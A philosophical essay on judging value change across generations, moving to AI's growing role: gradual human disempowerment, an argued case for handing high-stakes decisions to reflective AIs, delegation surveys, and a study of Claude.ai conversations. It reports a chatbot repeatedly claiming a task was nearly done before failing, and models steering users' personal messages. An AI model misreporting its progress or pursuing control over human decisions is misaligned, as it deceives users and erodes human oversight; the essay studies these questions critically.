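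This argument is more persuasive about distant futures than about most of the choices people face now. Forethought assumes that a future must match the correct view very closely to achieve most of its possible value, so even a small disagreement can lose much of that value. People deciding whether a town should keep an institution only need to agree which of two options is better, and they might do so while disagreeing about much else.

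People may also ignore the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Forethought suspects that many would find their reflective selves alien. An argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may leave her unmoved in an afternoon, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would struggle to see why online privacy matters. Ignoring such conclusions need not be irrational, because someone with a firm commitment could lose what she cares about most by deferring to long reflection, though someone with few settled convictions has little to lose.

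If people don't converge, they can still trade. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Old Person and New Person can't trade like this, because they never exist at the same time. Old Person could give up something for New Person's sake, but he would have to trust New Person to keep any promise in return, and the young Russian did not trust his older self to keep his promises.

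### Disagreement after the errors are gone

An idealised judge is most useful when a person's own aims already determine what counts as a mistake. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who takes his puppy to the park to make it happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew this, he would stop trying to please it, and neither his earlier nor his later self would have reason to object to the correction.

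Errors of logic are harder to correct than they look. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, would rather vacation in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. She will pay to swap one ticket for the next until she is back where she started, with less money. To be consistent, she has to give up at least one of these preferences, but logic doesn't determine which. Dropping the first puts San Francisco at the top of her list, dropping the second Los Angeles, and dropping the third New York. Carlsmith supposes that she would settle on New York. If she did, it would be because she cared more about the preferences that put it first, and a few years in California might have changed which preferences she cared about more.

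The same limits apply when a whole community disagrees. In the town that lets an AI system allocate its public housing, some older residents object because they believe the system makes more mistakes than the clerks did. If the town compares the records and finds that the system makes fewer, those residents may drop their objection. Others object because they think people should answer to their neighbors for such decisions, while many younger residents would hate to have their neighbors discuss their family's needs. These last two groups could accept everything in the records and still disagree.

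## Judging across generations

New Person can still remember disliking the idea of fatherhood, but people born after a change never held the earlier values or agreed to give them up. Some of them, like New Person's grandchildren, exist only because the change happened. By the time they are old enough to judge it, everyone who held the earlier values may be dead.

Imagine two towns, Ashby and Colne. Sixty years ago, people in both valued governing themselves. They filled the town hall for budget meetings and complained about any decision made without them. Their grandchildren are content to leave the budget to an AI system. In Ashby, children learned from parents and teachers, argued with them, and gradually lost interest in the meetings. In Colne, one AI system taught every child from the age of three, and it taught them to trust automated decisions.

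Many people would trust Ashby's contentment more than Colne's. Most theories about future generations predate this kind of case, and several imply the same judgment of both towns.

### People who would not have existed

Derek Parfit, who invented the story of the young Russian, also posed the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on which egg and sperm meet. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

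A modest change can replace a whole population quite quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a change alters one conception in ten in every generation, even among couples who would have met anyway, and that people choose partners at random. In the first generation, 90% of people would have existed without the change. A person in the second generation would have existed only if both her parents would have and her own conception was unaffected, so the share falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. It then falls to 48% in the third generation, 21% in the fourth and 4% in the fifth.

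Almost nobody in Colne's fifth generation could then complain that the schools had made them worse off. Their gladness would also be poor evidence that the schools were good, because the people who would have lived in their place would probably have been glad of their own history. Lenman makes this point about people who owe their existence to the world wars. Non-identity therefore weakens descendants' approval as much as their complaints, and anyone who uses it to dismiss the complaints should not cite the approval as support.

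Parfit still thought there were moral limits on what people may do to the future. He thought that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle works well for hunger or disease. It is less helpful in Colne, where we first have to decide whether people who are content without self-government are worse off. They and their great-grandparents would answer that question differently.

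Parfit's problem also does not cover children who are already alive when a change begins, since they exist either way. They will one day owe something to children of their own, and the change wrongs them if it leaves them unable to meet that duty while living decently themselves. The same applies to their children in turn, and this chain of duties can extend indefinitely. It also gives a first reason to treat the towns differently. Colne's first pupils, unlike Ashby's, grew up without learning how to raise and teach a child themselves, so they lost the means of passing anything on.

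### Sharing an idea of the good life

The philosopher Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that people have obligations only within a moral community, and that distant descendants belong to it only if we can recognise their idea of a good life as good. We know little about how they will live and less about what they will value. Golding therefore thought that obligations become more doubtful the further ahead we look. He suggested that if we owe very distant generations anything, it may be an obligation not to plan for them.

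On Golding's view, our obligations to future people shrink as their values diverge from ours. Economists often discount future benefits for time alone. *What Do We Owe Posterity?* (Partridge, 1981) gives the example of a 6% discount rate, at which $100 in ten years counts as $55.84 today. In a hundred years it would count as about 29 cents. Golding's discount has no fixed rate, and the present generation can influence it. We would owe our descendants less if we turned them into people we could not understand, and we would keep them in the community if we trained them to repeat our opinions. Neither seems a good reason to treat them differently.

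Golding's test would give the same result for Ashby and Colne, because the grandchildren in both have dropped the same ideal. He was also writing about people with whom the living "cannot expect in a literal sense to share a common life", which excludes children and grandchildren. But values change mostly between generations whose lives overlap.

According to Partridge, defenders of duties to posterity reply that we don't know the tastes of most living strangers either, yet we still have a duty not to endanger them. He adds that whatever music or sports our descendants prefer, they will need cropland, clean water and protection from radiation.

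The difficult question is whether agency is something every generation needs, like cropland, or a preference that can change, like a taste in music. There is a good case that every generation needs it, because people need some power to act whatever they want, including the power to find out whether they want something else. Someone in Colne might still say that she has all the power she needs, and that her great-grandparents thought theirs was necessary only because they enjoyed using it. She could be right about budget meetings, but it is harder to believe that she doesn't need the ability to replace the system if it began to treat her badly.

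De-Shalit (1998) is more hopeful about community than Golding, and suggests in *Future generations, obligations to* that obligations can rest on a sense of community that extends into the future. If a continuing argument holds such a community together, rather than a shared conclusion, Ashby's people still belong to one, because each generation answered the one before. In Colne, the older people had little chance to make their case themselves, because the children heard it from the system.

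### Content with the substitute

In the early 1970s, Los Angeles County wanted plants along a strip of road where a new culvert had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil, too little for natural trees to grow. Officials tried artificial trees, which had factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes and stood in epoxy-coated rock, but vandals tore some of them down.

In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (1973), Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, and that public policy could teach them to want environments that cost less to provide. He saw very little wrong with plastic trees, and thought artificial wildernesses might satisfy the people who visited them. He made this argument because he was concerned that money spent on preserving rare places did little for the poor. He was right that people learn to love wilderness, which many earlier generations feared.

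In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff argues that Krieger unintentionally showed what is wrong with utilitarian arguments for preservation. If forests matter only because they satisfy people, then a cheaper way of satisfying people is just as good. But this argument will persuade only readers who already object to plastic trees. People who had grown up among plastic trees are the ones whose satisfaction Krieger proposed to measure, and they might see nothing absurd in his conclusion.

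Krieger's reasoning also applies to any good that future people could learn to do without. On his view, if Colne's children can learn to be content without self-government, and automated administration is cheaper, the town has lost nothing. Colne's schools were suspect because they produced people who wanted what the town could easily supply, but by his argument, that is a reason to approve of them.

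The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied to Krieger in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He thought that even most environmentalists argued on Krieger's terms, by treating nature as a means of satisfying human wants and taking those wants as given. Someone who feels an obligation to a forest but defends it by talking about recreation has turned the obligation into a preference, which other people's preferences can outweigh. Tribe also argued that people are free when they choose what to want, and so what to become, rather than when they follow whatever wants they happen to have. Principles that they feel bound by guide this choice, even though those principles develop over time.

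This account better explains what might be missing in Colne. Ashby's people changed their principles by arguing from the ones they had, whereas Colne's children never had to choose, because the system gave them their wants along with the means of satisfying them. Tribe's account gives less reason to think that any particular ideal should survive. A community could reason its way from one principle to the next and end up with plastic trees, and Tribe would then have to say either that its reasoning went wrong or that the trees were acceptable.

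### Power over people not yet born

C. S. Lewis raised a different worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought that humanity's growing power over nature is in practice the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. He thought this was also true between generations. Each generation has some power over its successors, who reduce it by altering what they inherit and rebelling against tradition. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines were, because that generation would have already decided how they would use them.

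Lewis acknowledges that adults have always shaped children. He compares traditional teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper raising chicks for purposes the chicks know nothing about. The old teachers passed on values that they also had to live by. The people he calls Conditioners stand outside all such values and choose which ones to produce. Lewis doubts they could choose well, because after setting aside every inherited standard they would have only their own passing impulses to go by.

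His last step depends on his belief in an objective morality, which he calls the Tao and finds in many of the world's traditions. Someone who rejects that belief could reply that the Conditioners might care about people's happiness. But the comparison with birds does not depend on the Tao. We can still ask whether the teacher is bound by what she teaches, and whether the pupil can eventually do what the teacher does.

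Of these writers, Lewis offers the clearest way to distinguish Ashby from Colne. A mother in Ashby who taught her daughter to ignore town meetings lived with the consequences, and her daughter could later teach the opposite. In Colne the system was not subject to the rules it taught, and no pupil could take over its work. The people who built it may have been sincere, and may even have sent their own children to its schools. That would make them less like Lewis's poultry-keepers, but the children would be no more able to resist.

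Lewis sometimes takes his point too far. He counts contraception as a power over the unborn because the living use it to determine who will exist. By that definition, couples who delay having a baby by a month have power over everyone who descends from them. People surely worry about Colne because its schools fixed so narrowly what the children would later want, and a couple's timing has no such effect.

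### What the living need from their successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that you will live out your natural life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Even so, he thinks many people would lose confidence in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. He expects a similar reaction if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would die early. Scheffler concludes that much of what people value now depends on others living after them.

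In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reasons to care about future generations. We love humanity. We want to lead valuable lives, and the value of our lives partly depends on having successors. We value particular things and want them to last. We also have a kind of reciprocity with our successors, since they depend on us to exist and we depend on them to give our activities a point. All four reasons start from attachments people already have. He describes the attitude behind them as conservative, though not in the political sense.

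Scheffler draws on G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favor of valuable things that already exist. Suppose someone can either add something worth 5 without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Each option leaves the world 5 better off, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Cohen would keep the existing thing. Scheffler adds that valuing something requires attachment, and that people cannot be attached in this way to things that don't exist yet. The living can therefore value their town meetings, but not whatever their descendants will come to love instead.

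Scheffler's account explains why Ashby's grandparents minded the empty town hall. On his view, they have a stake in what happens after their deaths, whatever their grandchildren think of it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves objected in a review that he describes why future people matter to us when he should explain why they ought to. She also found it grotesque to give much weight to our own interest in living meaningfully when the happiness of quadrillions might be at stake. Scheffler can answer that he never offered this interest as the only reason to care about future people. Still, her objection has some force if the living use their need for successors as an excuse to control those successors.

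Anyone who did so might also fail to get what she needed. The cancer researcher wants people to continue her work because they see the point of it. If a school produced researchers who could not have wanted anything else, they might still find the cure, which would matter enormously. But the point of a festival or a style of painting lies more in people caring about it, so successors of that kind would be disappointing. Scheffler does not draw this conclusion, but it follows naturally from his examples, and it counts against Colne even if the system had taught the children to love town meetings.

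### Leaving the future to its inhabitants

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something you don't own, provided you don't ruin it for the next user. From French mortality tables, Jefferson calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He concluded that a majority of them could bind the country for about nineteen years, after which every law and constitution should expire. He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a bad law in place long after most people had turned against it.

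Madison replied the following February that a government that lapsed so regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave an interval with no government at all. Property would lose its value as the expiry date approached. The living also enjoyed improvements made by the dead, so they could fairly owe something in return, such as repayment of the debts that had paid for the Revolution. Pettigrew makes a similar argument about Blandine, who benefits from her earlier self's years of practice. Madison also defended tacit consent, the idea that people accept a law by not repealing it. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would have no basis, since everyone who came of age would first have to agree to it.

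Madison was probably right about constitutions, and few countries have tried Jefferson's scheme. Jefferson was right that inaction can hide disagreement. His idea of the living was also very selective. He enslaved hundreds of people during his life, and neither they nor any woman could vote on the laws he wanted renewed.

People usually cite the history of slavery as the reason not to let past generations decide. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) discuss the philosopher William MacAskill's warning about lock-in, which fixes one set of values so firmly that later people cannot revise it. If people in the eighteenth century had locked in their dominant values, we would still have slavery and discrimination against women. MacAskill sees a paradox, because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to keep values open to improvement.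 Persson and Savulescu point out that tolerance can also let in attitudes hostile to it, and the people with those attitudes may win.

Some people would reject even this minimal lock-in. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from living or future people. He adds that a policy of open-mindedness still overrides people who hold closed-minded and cautious views. This is true, but leaving the future alone is not neutral either. Colne's founders could have said that they were imposing nothing on anyone, since every adult had voted for the schools, but the people who got new values from those schools were three years old.

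Jefferson's principle applies equally well to Ashby and Colne, because the living in both towns are satisfied with what they have. The principle also gives them the right to change it, and his worry about repeal suggests asking whether they could use that right. Ashby's people could hold a meeting next week if they wanted their meetings back, but Colne's would need teachers, and the town has had none for sixty years.

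### How technology changes morals

People can give their descendants new values without a plan like Colne's. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra has studied what he calls techno-moral change, in which a technology alters the moral standards people use to judge it. The contraceptive pill is a standard example. It separated sex from reproduction, which weakened a common reason for condemning sex outside marriage, so people who grew up with the pill judged it differently from those who first debated it. Swierstra and his colleagues recommend writing scenarios that start from present moral views, introduce the technology, and imagine step by step how people would argue about it and where their views might settle.

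In *Mechanisms of Techno-moral Change*, John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2023) distinguish six ways this happens. This table gives simple examples of each.

| What the technology does | Example |
|---|---|
| Adds options | A prenatal test gives parents a choice that their own parents never faced. |
| Changes the cost of a decision | Donating by phone takes seconds, so refusing looks meaner. |
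| Enables new relationships | A child confides in an AI tutor. |
| Changes burdens and expectations in relationships | Friends with mobile phones expect an answer the same day. |
| Changes the balance of power | Employees can record a bullying manager. |
| Changes what people perceive | An ultrasound image makes a fetus look like a patient. |

These mechanisms are hard to notice because none of them requires anyone to persuade anyone else. Most of them were probably at work in Ashby too. Its people may think arguments led them to give up self-government, when automated administration had simply made the meetings seem a waste of an evening. Ashby's change was therefore less purely a matter of children answering their parents than it first appeared, and it differs from Colne's in degree.

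In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel examine the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and the definition of brain death, and argue that new technologies disrupt morality partly by making people unsure what is right. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had stopped working, doctors no longer knew whether she was alive, or whether they could switch the machine off. Uncertainty like this leads people to investigate, but it affects some groups more than others. Doctors and grieving families had to face the question of brain death decades before most people had heard of it.

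People who live through the uncertainty about a change can explain both sides, but their children often learn only the answer. A society that wants later generations to be able to judge the change should therefore record the arguments while people are still unsure, including those of the people it unsettled most. If there is no such record, the arguments may have been lost, or nobody may ever have had them. Ashby might have decades of angry letters to the local paper, while in Colne nothing would have prompted the children to write any.

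This research explains how values change, but not whether they improve. Taylor's test is whether a step removed an error, and it can sometimes settle the question of improvement for a single step, such as the discovery that a feared technology was harmless.

### Drift that every generation approves

The economist Robin Hanson, who also counts future AIs among humanity's descendants, thinks whole cultures may now be getting worse without their members noticing. On his account, cultures improve much as species do, through variation and selection. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated many whose customs served them badly. The survivors have since merged into a few very large cultures that rarely die out. Their values change faster than before, and selection does much less to correct bad changes. Companies and technologies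 still improve because many of them compete. Hanson's main evidence of harmful cultural change is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

Each generation in such a culture can approve of what it has become, because it judges by values that have themselves drifted. Hanson thinks people underestimate this danger, since they would be horrified by a machine that rewrote their values but let their culture do the same. He also doubts that better arguments explain most moral change, because people in the past often knew the same arguments and were not persuaded.

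That is less damaging than it sounds, because slaveholders could understand the case against slavery and still have too much money at stake to act on it. Hanson's standard is also hard to accept as a measure of what is good. He calls a culture adaptive if it survives and spreads, and slaveholding societies did both for centuries. Someone who values women's freedom to have few children need not abandon that value because a more fertile culture might replace hers. But a culture that disappears cannot pass on its best values, so she has some reason to take his warning seriously.

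His argument applies to Ashby as well as Colne, since values can drift badly even when children freely answer their parents. It also shows why a single teacher increases the danger. Suppose we could measure a town's attachment to self-government from 0 to 100, and each generation moved it by 5 points. If each move were equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance from the start after sixteen generations would be 5 × √16 = 20 points. If one system pushed every generation the same way, the distance would be 5 × 16 = 80 points. In both cases, each step would look equally small to the people living through it. Real children do not move at random, and fashion or shared technology can push them all in one direction, but they tend at least somewhat to turn against what their parents overdid.

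Colne could have kept some of that protection by leaving a fifth of its schools to human teachers and assigning pupils by lottery. If the two groups grew up to disagree about self-government, each would know people of the same age who saw it differently, and neither could attribute the disagreement to age or to the period they grew up in. The town would also still have people who knew how to run a school. But it would have had to start before the last teachers retired, when most parents were already pleased with the system and saw no reason to pay for anything else.

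## Who argues for and against handing control to AI, and from which standpoint

By late 2026, people were asking AI systems to carry out whole tasks as well as give advice. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, report that AI agents, which plan and complete a series of steps on someone's behalf, can book travel, make online payments and negotiate purchases. One agent ran a small store for a month, though it priced some goods below cost and people easily talked it into discounts. More than 70% of ChatGPT conversations now concern matters outside work. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, write that people increasingly use Claude for long tasks in which it has more autonomy. Neither source measures what share of all decisions AI systems now make.

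### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever seized power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but they also have influence because others need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably satisfied. Most production in the United States is done by people and for people, since about 60% of GDP goes to labor and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

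If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that did not. Workers would lose their wages, and with them much of their power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might seek legal protection, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI may leave people no work to move into.

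Their account of culture explains how people's wants could change in the process. They treat recipes, customs and ideologies as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all of them have needed human carriers, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems create ideas, pass them on and select among them, an idea could thrive because it suits those systems, even if it serves people badly. Hanson also worries that selection no longer corrects harmful cultural drift, but his argument doesn't depend on culture having non-human carriers.

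A small example dates from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about AI companions and advisers that supply much of a person's news, entertainment and affection, and about companies using AI to find what holds people's attention faster than anybody can learn to resist it.

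They define a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want, but acknowledge that culture shapes those wants. They note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Their measure is therefore ambiguous when wants change. Suppose people want ten things from their town's institutions, including a say in planning, and get all ten. Then an AI system takes over planning, and they get only nine. Thirty years later, they no longer want a say, so they get everything they want. The town is again perfectly aligned by their present wants, but still only 90% aligned by their original ones.

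Whether disempowerment is a catastrophe depends partly on how far it goes. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute when people can no longer afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them, and humanity may die out. It is hard to imagine a standpoint from which that would be acceptable. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little influence over where the economy or culture is going. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the cultural version is "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards do not fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

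That second verdict comes from the before-standpoint. People who value steering their society would regret losing the ability, but descendants who had never wanted it might not. A better argument is that a comfortable population without influence could not protect its comfort if conditions changed. Descendants could accept this argument without sharing their ancestors' love of self-government. But it turns the objection to relative disempowerment into a claim about risk, and nobody knows how likely such a population would be to go from comfort to ruin.

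### The case for handing over to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that people should aim for a future in which humans no longer make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It supports giving power to AI systems that think carefully about moral questions and change their priorities when they find good arguments for doing so. Such systems could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with a period of very rapid technological change. The essay opposes giving power to systems that maximise profit or preserve today's values.

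The essay compares a future organised around the right values, one organised around a compromise between reasonable moral views, and one not organised around any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second would have less than a tenth of the value of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. Leaving humans in charge would probably lead to the third, losing more than 99% of the possible value. These guesses explain why someone might accept large risks to avoid human control.

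Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only after AI systems had met six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other motives.
- Philosophical aptitude: they look for moral truths, sometimes disagree with people, and change their minds in response to evidence. Professional philosophers could help to assess this.
- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values.
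- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are vastly more capable than humans before they take over most decisions.
- Testing: they have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have advised humans on bigger decisions.

Ideally, an early handover should also be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. To prevent a power grab, governments might require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before acting on it.

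One route that Bentham's Bulldog favors could bypass most of these conditions. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, societies could give them political rights, and they might become numerous enough to make nearly all the decisions. We don't ask human voters to prove that they are wise. Likewise, if conscious AI systems deserve a vote because their interests matter, they deserve it whether or not they are coherent and good at philosophy. If they must first pass a test, the case for giving them power rests on their judgment, and the appeal to rights adds little.

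### Drift, lock-in and our children

In much of the essay, Bentham's Bulldog answers people who fear that reflective AIs would reach conclusions alien to human values, arguing that values will change enormously over long periods anyway. Humans are unlikely to remain in charge forever alongside far more capable systems, and their values would drift even if they did. Stopping the drift would require locking in present values, much as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on every later society. On this view, a future with alien values is not a drawback specific to handing over control.

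This is a good reply to anyone who wants values never to change, but it doesn't show that one change is as good as another. An emigrant's children will grow up with values different from hers wherever she settles, but she can still care which country she chooses. People can also keep the power to revise their values without deciding in advance what those values will be. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people with this power would often ignore good moral advice, for example about the suffering of wild animals. They may well do so, but this is an objection to how people would use their control, and it would apply even if that control could last.

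Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that the difficulty of undoing a handover makes it riskier. Humans could keep power now and pass it to AI later, or AI systems could take power now and perhaps pass it back, and Bentham's Bulldog finds it unclear why the first option should be safer. But people who hold power can hand it over whenever they choose, while getting it back would require the AI systems to comply and enough people who still knew how to govern. This may matter little if the systems are aligned, but people would want a way back mainly in case the systems had only seemed aligned.

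Another argument appeals to an idealised self. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have reason to pursue whatever they would value after more reflection, just as someone about to drink a poisoned liquid has reason not to, because she would not want it if she knew more. But the person in the poison case is only mistaken about the facts, and different ways of idealising a person may produce selves with different aims. This is a problem for the essay's proposed compromise, in which, if there are no moral truths, AI systems would decide as a parliament would, with seats divided according to the moral theories people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of seats go to those who want the greatest total welfare, 30% to those who see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% to those who think an extra life is good only above a certain level of welfare. Another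 method of reflection might reverse the first and last figures.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that arbitrary reflection could be disastrous, and would trust only systems that had proved their philosophical ability. But people would have to certify that ability using their current judgment. If a system reached a conclusion that most philosophers found absurd, they could not easily tell whether it had surpassed them or made a mistake. The essay compares a human veto over wise AI systems to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. However, the result of a chess game shows who chose better because the beginner and the champion both want to win, and people who disagree about values may have no shared goal to settle their dispute.

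A more appealing argument for handing control to AI compares it to leaving society to our children. People expect future generations to disagree with them, yet most would oppose locking in present values, so perhaps they should be equally willing to hand over to AI systems. But children have to live in the society they inherit, and they have usually spent years arguing with their parents. If AI took control instead, those children would have to live under decisions they didn't make.

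Bentham's Bulldog could answer that conscious AI systems would also be heirs, and far more numerous ones. The essay cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If a handover improved the lives of only one in a million of them, it would still help a billion digital minds for each human who lost influence. This argument is powerful for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's interests, but less so for someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves or who expects that human laws could protect digital minds too.

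The essay ultimately relies on an idealised judge, with AI systems doing the reflecting. For people who judge by their present values, it also offers an agreement in which humans would keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space. Many might find this attractive, since few people have plans for distant galaxies. But humans would keep the solar system only as long as the AI systems honoured the agreement.

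### Whether people could prosper without power

Some people defend peaceful disempowerment on economic grounds, without assuming that AI systems would be wiser. Aristocracies lost much of their relative power through industrialisation, but the economy grew, so aristocrats did not have to become worse off, and many other people gained. They argue that humans could likewise keep owning land, businesses and shares, and live on the income as retired people do. The law would protect them, just as it protects each person today from the much greater combined strength of everyone else.

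Critics of handing control to AI ask what people would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. People could trade their property, but only if the machines respected their ownership. Human law might not ensure that, just as chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law. Retired people, who are supported by others' work, are a limited comparison, because the workers who fund pensions expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners can vote. People would lack both protections if AI systems never retired and humans no longer had much political influence.

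Even if everyone obeyed the law, people's share of wealth might slowly shrink. Suppose humans and AI systems each own half of all capital, and the humans' capital grows by 3% a year while the AI systems' grows by 6%. After fifty years, humans would be more than four times as rich as before, but their share would have fallen to about 19%. They could buy far more of anything that machines made cheaply. But if the price of land had risen in line with total wealth, they could afford only about 38% as much land as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about energy and raw materials, so people with a shrinking share of wealth could end up with less of some necessities than they had before.

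The economic argument has the advantage of appealing to things people want both before and after a change, such as food, health and security, but it leaves out the value some people place on governing themselves. The example of the aristocracy is persuasive partly because most people who hear it have no titles to lose and live by the values that replaced the aristocracy's. An aristocrat who cared most about rank might not have thought that continued comfort made up for losing it.

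### What people would keep for themselves

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI before which tasks they would want to hand over to it. The survey covered nine areas of life, including travel, money, work and mental health, with five scenarios for each. Each person was randomly given one scenario per area, which produced about 2,600 judgments, or roughly 58 per scenario.

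People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas but did not independently predict how much automation people wanted. In written answers, many were happy for an agent to do much of a task if a person stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision.

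Many of these people seem to want to keep authority even over work they would gladly give up. Wheeler and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Such answers are useful to anyone who judges a handover by the values people hold beforehand, because they record how much control people would be willing to hand over.

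What people are willing to hand over to AI may change, however. People who had used AI for a task wanted more automation of it. Using AI may have changed their preferences, or people who already liked the idea of automation may have tried it first, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Asking the same people again after several years of use would help. Even then, a greater willingness to delegate could mean that they had lost a baseless fear or that they had stopped valuing something.

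### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who already used chatbots daily. They followed them between April and June 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They felt better able to complete tasks, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer felt more able to influence or navigate large institutions.

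One participant, a business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She still kept using it. She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and said it brought out "a version of me that I need to be". Another participant, Travis, was relieved to have help with data analysis but worried about "getting dumb" when he felt tempted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. Many participants also feared what AI would do to society. Elsa, an actor and writer, said she felt powerless to stop it.

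Kulveit and colleagues predict something like this combination, in which individuals feel more capable while people collectively lose influence. The study cannot confirm their prediction because it measured how participants felt about society, not their influence over it. It also recruited only daily users, so it missed anyone who had given up on chatbots.

Beacock and colleagues warn that a greater sense of agency may not bring lasting ability or real power. Rhonda knows best whether she feels more capable, and leaving a cult is a substantial gain that other people could verify. Travis's worry is harder to settle by asking him. Someone could give him the same analysis to do with and without a chatbot, and compare the results with work he did before he started using one. If he had become worse on his own, he might still reasonably think using the chatbot was worthwhile, but he would know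 how much ability he had lost.

### What users rate highly and later regret

Actual conversations can reveal some things that interviews don't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because they could rarely observe what happened to users afterwards, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user in these ways.

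Severe problems were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred fewer than once in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, over the course of 50 or more exchanges, the model wrote romantic messages for users and told them when to send them, and the users appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some users later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".

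In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. These conversations also became more common in the set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term approval may reward disempowering behavior, but add that people may want to defer to AI.

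Users form both the ratings and the regrets after receiving an answer, but the regrets come later. A man can approve of a message because it sounds confident, then change his mind when his girlfriend asks who wrote it. A developer who collected only his rating would learn that he liked the message, but not that he later regretted it. The reported regrets don't show how many users were sorry, though, because someone whose message worked had little reason to come back and report it.

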